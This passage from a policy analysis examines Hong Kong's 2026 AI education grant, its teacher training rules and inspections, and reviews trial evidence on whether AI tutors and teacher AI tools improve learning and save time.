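Schools may spend the grant on AI tools and services, and on activities that improve pupils' AI literacy. They may not spend it on renovations, food, banquets, publicity, or AI courses for teachers and parents.

The Bureau's lists of permitted and improper uses do not mention staff pay. But the Bureau limits the money to tools, services and pupils' activities, so a school that used it to hire an AI coordinator or a supply teacher would probably be breaking the rules. The rules are less clear on in-house development, because a school may build its own language model and could argue that a programmer's pay is part of the cost. It can certainly hire an outside company to do the same job.

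Even if the Bureau let schools spend the grant on salaries, HK$19,000 a month is less than a newly qualified teacher earns, and schools must not spend the whole grant on a single item.

Schools receive a separate annual payment for technicians, the Information Technology Staffing Support Grant. A technician can set up accounts and fix computers, but cannot take over a teacher's classes while the teacher works out how to use AI in them. The grant also predates the Blueprint, so schools were already receiving it when some told EdUHK they were short of manpower.

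The AI grant also creates work. By the end of the programme, each school that accepts it must:

- use AI in teaching at least three subjects, with at least two year groups in each, and produce at least six lesson examples or sets of materials
- hold at least three open lessons, each in a different subject
- hold at least three sessions at which teachers share their experience
- run or join at least two pupil activities on AI literacy
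- write AI into its school plan, keep separate accounts and send the Bureau two reports

The Bureau lists publicity, such as sharing sessions, as improper spending, so schools apparently have to pay for these compulsory events from other funds.

The workload would total 124 hours if each set of materials took ten hours, each open lesson or sharing session took four, each pupil activity took ten, and all the paperwork took 20. Small schools have the same duties as large ones, so this would be about 2.5 hours per teacher at a school with 50 teachers, but more than six at a school with 20.

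Most schools can manage this over two years. But if a school misses a report or leaves a commitment unfinished, the Bureau may demand the whole HK$500,000 back, including money already spent.

The Education Bureau's main answer to the staff shortage is AI. In its August 2026 circular, *Holistic Planning of School-based Digital Education and Related Teacher Training*, the Bureau asks principals to tell teachers that AI is there to take over tedious tasks and free up time for pupils. But a school that is short of staff must first find time for teachers to learn the tools.

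### How many schools took the grant

Schools had to apply for the money by 28 February 2026, and their principals had to sign an undertaking to meet the conditions.

Nearly all publicly funded schools seem to have taken the grant. On 25 June, RTHK's *'New blueprint to help students excel under AI era'* (2026) reported that each publicly funded school had been given HK$500,000. The news site Metro HK reported on 7 September that the Bureau had already paid the grants. Neither gave the number of applicants, nor did the Secretary for Education, Christine Choi Yuk-lin, when she answered a lawmaker's question about the programme in July. She referred to schools "with approved applications", so a few may never have applied.

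Grants to all 982 publicly funded schools would cost HK$491 million, which matches the "about HK$500 million" in official documents. But the Bureau set that budget before the applications came in, so it doesn't show whether every school received a grant.

If take-up is high, nearly every publicly funded school will have promised to teach with AI in at least three subjects by August 2028. If schools keep that promise, a survey like EdUHK's would find very few of them still delaying, even if only a handful of teachers at each school used AI.

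### Thirty hours of training

From 2026/27, teachers must spend at least 30 hours on digital education in each three-year cycle of professional development. These hours count towards the 150 they already had to complete (China Daily, 2026), which leaves less time for courses on other subjects. Teachers partway through a cycle need at least ten hours of digital education in 2026/27.

The Bureau wants every teacher to take basic courses in AI literacy and in using AI in their subject. Principals and the teachers who coordinate digital education also have to learn how to lead the introduction of AI. Universities, sponsoring bodies, professional associations and schools can provide the training.

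The Bureau has promised at least 50,000 training places a year until 2028/29. One place is one teacher on one course, so the amount of training depends on how long the courses are. If Hong Kong has 55,000 primary and secondary teachers, or roughly one for every 12 pupils, and each needs ten hours of training a year, they need 550,000 hours in total. To supply that with 50,000 places, the average course would have to last 11 hours. If the average course lasts three hours, the places cover only 27% of the requirement, and other providers and schools' own training days would have to supply the rest.

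By late August 2026 the Bureau had listed about 20 courses for the new school year, with more to follow. It had also launched an online course on AI literacy, which large numbers of teachers can take without anyone having to cover their lessons.

Schools cannot use the AI grant to send teachers on outside courses. Lawmaker Ginny Man asked why in February 2026. Choi replied that each programme has its own purposes and that the grant's do not include teachers' courses, according to *LCQ10*, the Hong Kong Government's record of the exchange. This restates the rule without explaining it. A better defence is that the Bureau provides training separately, so a school that also paid for courses might duplicate public spending.

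Man also pointed out that an earlier programme paid for AI courses for secondary science teachers but left out primary teachers. Choi said the Bureau already ran its own courses for primary science and had no plans to pay for outside ones. A primary school that wants a university course for its staff therefore has to fund it another way.

It is unclear whether 30 hours of training will be enough to give teachers confidence. Choi promised the Legislative Council's education panel more practical training and called teachers' average self-rating of 5 out of 10 "fair enough", according to The Standard. Practice is a sensible way to build confidence, and a lecture on how chatbots work would do little to help. But the rule only requires practising teachers to attend for a set number of hours, without showing what they can do at the end. Student teachers will have to pass an assessment in digital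 education, which is becoming a compulsory part of their degrees.

The training should still help schools where nobody understands AI. In 2026/27 the Bureau also plans to give about 300 schools direct support with AI-assisted teaching. If it chose schools that were delaying, it could reach most of them, since EdUHK's 40% would be about 390 of the 982 publicly funded schools. The Bureau has not said how it will choose, and schools already keen on AI may be the first to ask.

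### Plans, visits and inspections

The new duties and checks arrive in quick succession:

| Date | What schools must do | What the Bureau plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 school year | Put digital education in their plans, set up a task force, start the new training | Visit schools to see how they are getting on and collect good examples |
| By 30 September 2027 | Send an interim report on the grant | – |
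| 2027/28 school year | Finish what they promised in return for the grant | Inspect digital education |
| 31 August 2028 | Stop spending the grant | Take back unspent money |
| By 30 September 2028 | Send a final report | Decide whether to reclaim grants from schools that fell short |

The requirements and the grant cover slightly different groups of schools. In the Blueprint, the Bureau requires publicly funded schools to include digital education in their plans. It addressed the August circular to all schools except international schools and those of the English Schools Foundation. Local private schools therefore received the circular's instructions, although they cannot get the grant.

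Choi told the education panel that the first inspections would look at how schools plan and how well they use the HK$500,000. Tang Fei, the education sector's legislator, said the timetable was tight and schools were worried about how inspectors would judge digital education in lessons. He asked for small-group training or demonstration lessons as soon as possible. Choi answered that, whatever the teaching method, a good lesson depends on what pupils learn, how they learn it and whether they meet the lesson's aims.

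Her answer ought to protect a teacher who gives an excellent lesson without AI. But it is hard to reconcile with the Blueprint, in which the Bureau tells schools to build AI into learning activities and assessment in every subject, so a cautious principal will probably make sure an inspector sees AI being used.

Tang makes a strong point about timing. A teacher who starts a training cycle in September 2026 has until August 2029 to complete the 30 hours, so inspectors will arrive before many teachers have finished. The Bureau is also still updating its subject guides to include AI and will not finish until 2027/28.

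The grant will eventually supply the demonstrations he asked for. If all 982 schools do what they promised, they will hold at least 2,946 open lessons and produce 5,892 lesson examples or sets of materials. They have until August 2028, so many of these may come too late to help schools prepare for inspection.

Another lawmaker, Ng Wun-kit, asked in July 2026 whether the Bureau had set performance indicators for the money. In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ6*, Choi pointed to the Blueprint's action points and dates, schools' self-evaluations, visits and focus groups. The Bureau can use these to check whether a school bought the tools and held the lessons, but none of them compares what pupils learned with and without AI.

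### Why the government will not choose one system for everybody

Ng also asked why the government does not buy secure cloud services and language models for all schools, to narrow the gaps between them. Choi replied that a single product would leave schools less room to adapt to their own pupils and subjects, and that AI changes too fast for a fixed standard. She added that a single product might discourage companies from developing products for schools. In her view, differences between schools are inevitable at first, and the Bureau's job is to make sure every school reaches a minimum level while letting the keenest schools move ahead.

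Her point about speed is convincing. A model the government chose for all schools in 2026 could be out of date well before the grant ends, and a bad choice would affect every school.

Free choice also has a drawback, mostly for the schools that are behind. Choi encouraged schools to compare what different companies offer, but doing that well takes somebody who can judge whether a product is accurate, safe and worth the price. Schools that delayed AI because they had no such person will struggle with the task, and having HK$500,000 to spend gives them a larger decision to make with no more expertise.

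The language model that Hong Kong Education City is building may give the Bureau most of the advantages of a common system without forcing any school to use it. Choi reported in July that the science pilot of Education City's AI Assistant was complete. If the assistant works well, a school without an expert could start with it, and other schools could keep buying what they prefer.

Ng said that schools' own computer systems could not exchange data smoothly with the Bureau's. Choi confirmed that the Bureau does not support links between them, citing security and privacy, and said that schools can submit data through the Bureau's own online systems. A school that keeps its records in another system presumably has to transfer or retype some of them. For a school office short of staff, ending that duplication might save more time than a chatbot that drafts letters.

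### Which subjects the money will reach

In February, Man asked for a teaching framework because members of the education sector felt the grant had an aim but no clear guidance on how to teach. Choi said one was coming, and in June the Bureau published its AI literacy framework and its Guide to Using AI in Teaching alongside the Blueprint.

In *Hong Kong's AI education blueprint*, Kwok and Lam (2026) of Our Hong Kong Foundation welcomed these measures but also called for a framework for teaching with AI, case studies, and closer collaboration between officials, researchers and schools. They want every subject to include AI literacy in its learning aims, and teachers to use AI where it deepens pupils' thinking. They warned that merely urging busy teachers to use more AI would lead to "token gestures or quiet resistance".

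Their evidence comes from the Foundation's 2025 survey. About two-thirds of teachers said they integrated AI tools in their classrooms, well below the 91% who had used AI at all, and the share varied widely by subject:

| Subject taught | Teachers who reported using AI in their teaching |
|---|---|
| Information and communication technology | About 89% |
| Languages and science | 70% |
| Mathematics | About 44% |
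| Visual arts, music and history | 40% |

Kwok and Lam describe the question slightly differently for the computing, language and science teachers, as teaching pupils to use AI tools, but the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain.

The grant does little to close the gap between subjects. A school has to use AI in only three subjects, so it can meet the condition with computing, English and science, where most teachers already use AI, and change nothing in mathematics or music. Leaving those two subjects as they are may be right if AI is less useful in them, but the Bureau's stated aim is AI for all subjects. Subject-specific training and examples are more likely than the grant to achieve that. The Bureau plans to publish a collection of school examples in 2026/27, but they will come from a programme for science, where most teachers already use AI.

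### The case against a ban

Hong Kong is encouraging pupils to use AI while some other places restrict it. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026), Education Week reported that the two largest US school districts had announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, which take children up to about 14. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

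Choi had made her case against bans two months earlier, so she was not replying to either city. According to *Education chief says students must master technology* (Yiu, 2026), she argued that pupils barred from using technology at school will still have it at home. She said that if schools forbid it because children can't yet handle it, the children will never learn to, although they will live in a digital future. She also said that technology would support teachers, not replace them.

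She was talking about electronic devices and technology in general. Her arguments are weaker against a ban on chatbots alone, because pupils could still type an essay, program a robot or use a science simulation.

The main argument for limiting chatbots is that a pupil who hands a task to one may not practise the skill it should build. The Bureau accepts this danger. In its August circular it tells schools that pupils should not "outsource their thinking" to AI, and in the Blueprint it lists overdependence, plagiarism and privacy risks. Choi's point about home use can also support a ban, because if children can use chatbots every evening, school may be the only place where they reliably work without them.

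Her claim that pupils will never learn is persuasive for 16-year-olds, who will soon be using AI at work or university. It is much less persuasive for seven-year-olds, who have years to learn, and today's chatbots will probably be obsolete by the time they leave school.

Hong Kong's rules for young children are closer to New York's than the word "ban" suggests, because the Bureau's Guide advises against letting primary pupils use generative AI on their own. The two disagree most clearly about pupils of about 12 to 14. Hong Kong wants them to start using AI on their own, while New York does not want them to use it at school. Hong Kong and Los Angeles also disagree about older teenagers.

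A ban on pupils' use would not necessarily lower the share of schools that use AI either, because EdUHK's measure covers teaching and administrative work. A school could still count as using AI if its teachers wrote worksheets with a chatbot or its office staff used one to draft letters.

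## Evidence on whether AI helps pupils and teachers

The teachers in EdUHK's survey expected AI to reduce their paperwork, and the researchers hoped schools would use it to strengthen pupils' control of their own learning. There is little evidence yet that AI does either. In one good trial, teachers in England spent less time preparing lessons when they used AI, but researchers have barely studied its effect on paperwork. Pupils have learned more with AI in some trials and less in others, and the few researchers who measured pupils' control of their learning found little improvement.

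### EdUHK's mathematics platform

EdUHK is piloting a mathematics platform in Hong Kong called EASE (Efficient Adaptive System for Education), which a team led by Professor Yan Zi developed in 2024. Since June 2025, 2,200 pupils at ten secondary and six primary schools have tried it. On 25 August 2026 EdUHK announced that EASE "significantly enhances academic performance".

The platform marks each answer immediately and analyses the mistakes. If a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, for example, the analysis could show that she added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. The software also tracks each pupil's accuracy and typical errors over time to assess progress, and gives harder questions to pupils who do well and easier ones to those who struggle. Teachers get AI-written summaries of how the class is doing and what individual pupils need.

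EdUHK's figures come from a "focus group trial" in the first half of 2026. EdUHK does not say how many pupils took part.

| Measure | Frequent users (at least eight times a month) | Light users (three times a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Homework handed in | 70% | About 30% |
| Voluntary exercises completed | About 456 | 2 |
| Accuracy on exercises outside school after 12 weeks | 72% | Little improvement |
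| Accuracy on homework after 12 weeks | 82% | Little improvement |

Pupils in the trial started with 50% to 54% accuracy, so the frequent users gained roughly 20 percentage points on exercises and 30 on homework. These are large gains, but EdUHK compared pupils who used EASE often with pupils who used it rarely, and it does not mention assigning them at random. A pupil who does 456 extra exercises would probably improve with a printed workbook too. Frequent users may also have had keener teachers or more help at home.

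China News Service (2026) reported that regular users outperformed pupils who never used the platform, but gave no figures for the non-users. This comparison has the same weakness unless the non-users were chosen at random.

The measures are also hard to interpret. If pupils do their homework on EASE, those who hand it in will log on more often, so part of the homework gap results from how frequent users are defined. Accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. A pupil who gets half of the medium questions right might get three-quarters of the easy ones right, so her accuracy would rise after the platform moved her down a level, even if she had learned nothing. Accuracy would understate the progress of a strong pupil who moved up.

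Good practice scores don't guarantee good test scores. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave high school pupils in Türkiye different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without it but scored 17% worse on a later test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils with a version that gave hints and withheld answers solved 127% more practice problems than those without ChatGPT but did no better on the test.

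EASE sets questions for pupils rather than answering theirs, so it may not have this problem, but the published results don't include a test taken without the platform. They show that some pupils will practise a great deal on EASE and that their accuracy there rises, but not how much of the rise is due to EASE. EdUHK could find out by randomly choosing which classes start a term later, then giving every class the same written test before the late starters begin.

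### What stronger studies find about learning

Weak comparisons are common in research on AI in schools. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that all 39 published meta-analyses of AI in education, each combining the results of many studies, found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a college professor in Indiana, examined 14 of them and found serious flaws. In one of the underlying studies, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. The extra teaching alone could explain that result.

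The AI Hub for Education's review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), is a more reliable guide. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University aimed to include only studies with strong evidence of cause and effect, and 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection qualified, or about 3%. Among the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or close substitutes, but only 32 passed the checks, which covered relevance and details such as whether the groups were alike at the start.

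Walker and colleagues found that AI is more likely to help when pupils use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work. Neither use improves learning consistently. Schwartz (2026) stressed in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that even the promising uses came with caveats.

The evidence against letting AI do the work is fairly direct. Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT took 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Another team studied an American mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, older students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot. When they later faced similar problems under supervision, their odds of answering correctly fell by about 25% relative to problems with graphs, which are harder to paste.

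Results for AI as a study aid are mixed. These are some of the trials with school pupils:

| Pupils | What they used | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in Sierra Leone, mathematics | Google's Guided Learning in half of their lessons for eight weeks | Usual lessons | 0.258 standard deviations higher |
| 770 in Taiwan, programming | AI tutor, with exercises chosen to suit each pupil | Same tutor, with exercises in a fixed order | 0.15 standard deviations higher |
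| 391 in Germany, English essays | AI feedback | Teacher feedback | No significant difference |
| 344 in England, reading | A chatbot to study two texts | Taking notes | Lower comprehension and recall |

A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 up about ten places, and a gain of 0.15 about six.

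The Taiwanese trial is the closest to EASE because it tested whether it helps to match exercises to each pupil. It lasted five months and ended with an exam pupils took without assistance. The result makes it plausible that EASE's way of choosing questions is useful, although the gain was much smaller than the rise in accuracy EdUHK reported.

The distinction between explaining and doing the work doesn't account for all the results. In one trial, American college students learned more when a chatbot immediately gave them the answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. Most of the newer trials also took place in universities, so their findings may not apply to 12-year-olds in Hong Kong's schools. Google's charity helped pay for the review, and Google helped run the trial in Sierra Leone, which tested a Google product.

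### One trial in full

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested an AI tutor with more than 6,000 pupils aged about 11 to 14 at 20 schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The tutor was part of NUMI, a mathematics practice platform that the researchers had built for the experiment. The trial ran as follows:

1. In late March 2026 pupils spent one lesson on NUMI. They watched a short video and practised one of two topics, which the software assigned at random.
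2. The software also gave half of the pupils, chosen at random, an AI tutor. The others had the same videos, questions and worked solutions without it.
3. A separate random draw decided who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The other pupils could move on more freely.
4. About a week later, pupils answered four test questions in class, two on the topic they had practised and two on the other topic.

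If the AI group did better on both the practised and unpractised topics, its pupils might simply be stronger at mathematics. A gain on the practised topic alone would suggest that the tutor had helped.

The youngest pupils' topics included dividing fractions. A pupil given 3/4 ÷ 2/5 could ask the tutor for help getting started. The tutor might offer two first steps, such as multiplying 3/4 by 5/2 or by 2/5, and have the pupil choose the right one. The first is correct and gives 15/8. After a wrong answer, the tutor took the pupil through the solution with further questions. Pupils without the tutor saw the worked solution and could click past it.

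Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and answered fewer questions, but recovered better from mistakes. Among pupils who had to get three questions right in a row, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer to do so.

The effect a week later was small. Among the same pupils, 40.2% of those with AI and 37.0% of those without it correctly answered the test question on the first exercise they had practised. If the tutor had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. This was also the most favourable of several comparisons. There was almost no difference on the matching question from the unpractised topic, and Walker and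 colleagues report no overall improvement in delayed learning.

A three-point gain is still respectable for a single lesson, since practising the first exercise with neither AI nor the three-in-a-row rule raised test scores by only about 4.3 points. Oreopoulos told FutureEd, an American education think tank, that the study offered "some hints that it has some positive value".

The most important result for EASE is the effect of the three-in-a-row rule. Without AI, the rule raised the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but pupils who worked under it did no better a week later. EdUHK's accuracy figures could similarly overstate how much pupils remember.

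Another difficulty is getting pupils to use an AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is a two-year study of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning site Khan Academy. Pupils' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

### Pupils' control of their own learning

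EdUHK also presents EASE as a way to build metacognition. Pupils estimate their homework scores and then compare their estimates with the actual results. Frequent users' estimates were off by 22% and light users' by about 30%, which EdUHK takes as a sign that the platform helps pupils monitor their progress.

The difference may simply reflect higher scores. If two pupils both expect full marks, the one who gets 82% is out by 18 points and the one who gets 54% is out by 46. EdUHK would need to show that frequent users' estimates improved more than those of similar pupils with the same scores.

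Choosing what to practise next is also part of controlling one's own learning, and the software on EASE makes much of that choice. Angel Chung, who led the Taiwanese trial, told The Hechinger Report that students "usually don't know what they don't know". That is a good reason to let software choose the exercises, but pupils who rely on it may improve at mathematics without getting better at directing their own study.

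Three trials in the Stanford review measured something close to metacognition:

- At a Taiwanese high school, 90 pupils took part in a trial of ChatGPT's Study Mode, which prompts users with questions. Those who used it scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking, but not significantly higher on regulating their own learning.
- In Germany, 241 pupils used chatbots with or without extra prompts about learning strategies or the value of the subject. The prompts did not significantly increase pupils' use of learning strategies.
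- In Spain, university students judged their own understanding more accurately when software controlled their access to a chatbot than when they could use it freely. They did not significantly outperform students who had no chatbot.

The English reading trial suggests that pupils' impressions are an unreliable guide to how much AI helps them learn. The pupils preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, but they learned least when they used only the chatbot.

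None of these trials tested the teacher training that EdUHK recommends, but they give no reason to expect pupils to gain these skills just by using AI.

### Teachers' workload in Britain

The most recent large survey of AI's effect on teachers' time is British. YouGov questioned 1,033 teachers from across the United Kingdom between 16 and 29 June 2026 for *AI in Education 2026: Working it out*, a report by the education technology exhibition Bett and the computer maker Lenovo. YouGov weighted the sample to match the teaching population, according to Bett's *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (2026).

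Kenney gives the results for the 80% of teachers who used AI for work:

| Effect of AI | On workload | On hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Less | 51% | 35% |
| The same | 40% | 55% |
| More | 9% | 4% |

At least 16% of users therefore had a lighter workload without working fewer hours. Duncan Verry, a director at Bett, said the time comes back "and something else fills it", according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*. A teacher who finishes a worksheet early may use the time to mark books or ring a parent, which can be good for the school but doesn't shorten the working day.

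Teachers may also feel that AI lightens their workload even when it saves no time, because editing a draft can be less tiring than writing one from scratch. Many of the reported time savings are small. Among teachers who used AI at least weekly, 20% said they saved one hour a week, 19% said two, and 15% said less than one.

All these answers depend on teachers guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. Bett and Lenovo both do business in education technology, but the finding that most users work as long as before does little to promote it.

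### Trials of teachers' AI use

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect by comparing teachers who use it with similar teachers who don't. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 259 science teachers at 68 English schools. For ten weeks in the summer term of 2024, teachers at half of the schools prepared lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13 with ChatGPT and a guide to using it. The rest used conventional materials.

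According to Tes, a magazine for teachers, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons and the other group spent 81.5, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. The researchers detected no decline in the quality of the lesson plans. In a 50-hour working week, 25 minutes is less than 1%, so other work could easily take up the time saved. A teacher who spent five hours a week on all lesson preparation, and saved 31% of that, would gain about an hour and a half, close to what many regular users reported in the British survey.

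The 31% reduction is surprisingly large, however. The teachers used ChatGPT for only about a third of these lessons, and usually to plan one activity in each. If every lesson took equally long to prepare, ChatGPT would have had to cut preparation time by over 90% for the lessons where they used it. They may have used it mainly for the lessons that took longest to prepare, or reused its materials elsewhere. Some of the difference between the groups may also be due to chance.

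A later trial suggests that AI can make teaching more convenient for teachers but leave pupils worse off. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth studied 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Türkiye. For ten weeks in spring 2025, a randomly chosen group of teachers had access to a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. The rest taught as usual and could use other AI tools.

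Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their lessons less enjoyable, interesting and important, though nobody had told them about the assistant. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 down about four places. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers' classes had done worse before the experiment.

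The researchers did not watch any lessons, so they can't be sure why. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. If he is right, using the output unchanged saves teachers the most time but harms pupils. He says that in his own university teaching, improving the output takes so long that AI saves him no time.

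The effect of AI may depend on the task. At an American university, teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave students nearly twice as much feedback in the same time, and the feedback was of higher quality. The students then revised their essays better but did not score significantly higher on a later test. In another American trial, teachers received AI summaries of pupils' assignments, much like those in EASE. Their pupils completed more assignments, but class scores did not improve.

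### The missing evidence on office work

Hong Kong's teachers hoped AI would save them time on administration, but none of these trials measured that. Of the 12 studies of AI for educators in the Stanford review, only the Turkish one describes a tool that also covered administration, and teachers there used it mainly for lecture notes, exercises and exams.

In the British survey, 39% of teachers who used AI used it to draft letters and emails to parents, and 39% used it to write pupil reports. The published results don't show how much time they saved on either task.

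Using AI for minutes and routine letters may be a safer way to save time than using it for lesson materials, because they don't affect how interesting a lesson is. A school could measure the time saved at almost no cost. Before each staff meeting, someone would toss a coin to decide whether AI drafts the minutes, and whoever is responsible for them would record how long they take, including corrections. After 20 or 30 meetings, the school would know whether AI saves it substantial time.
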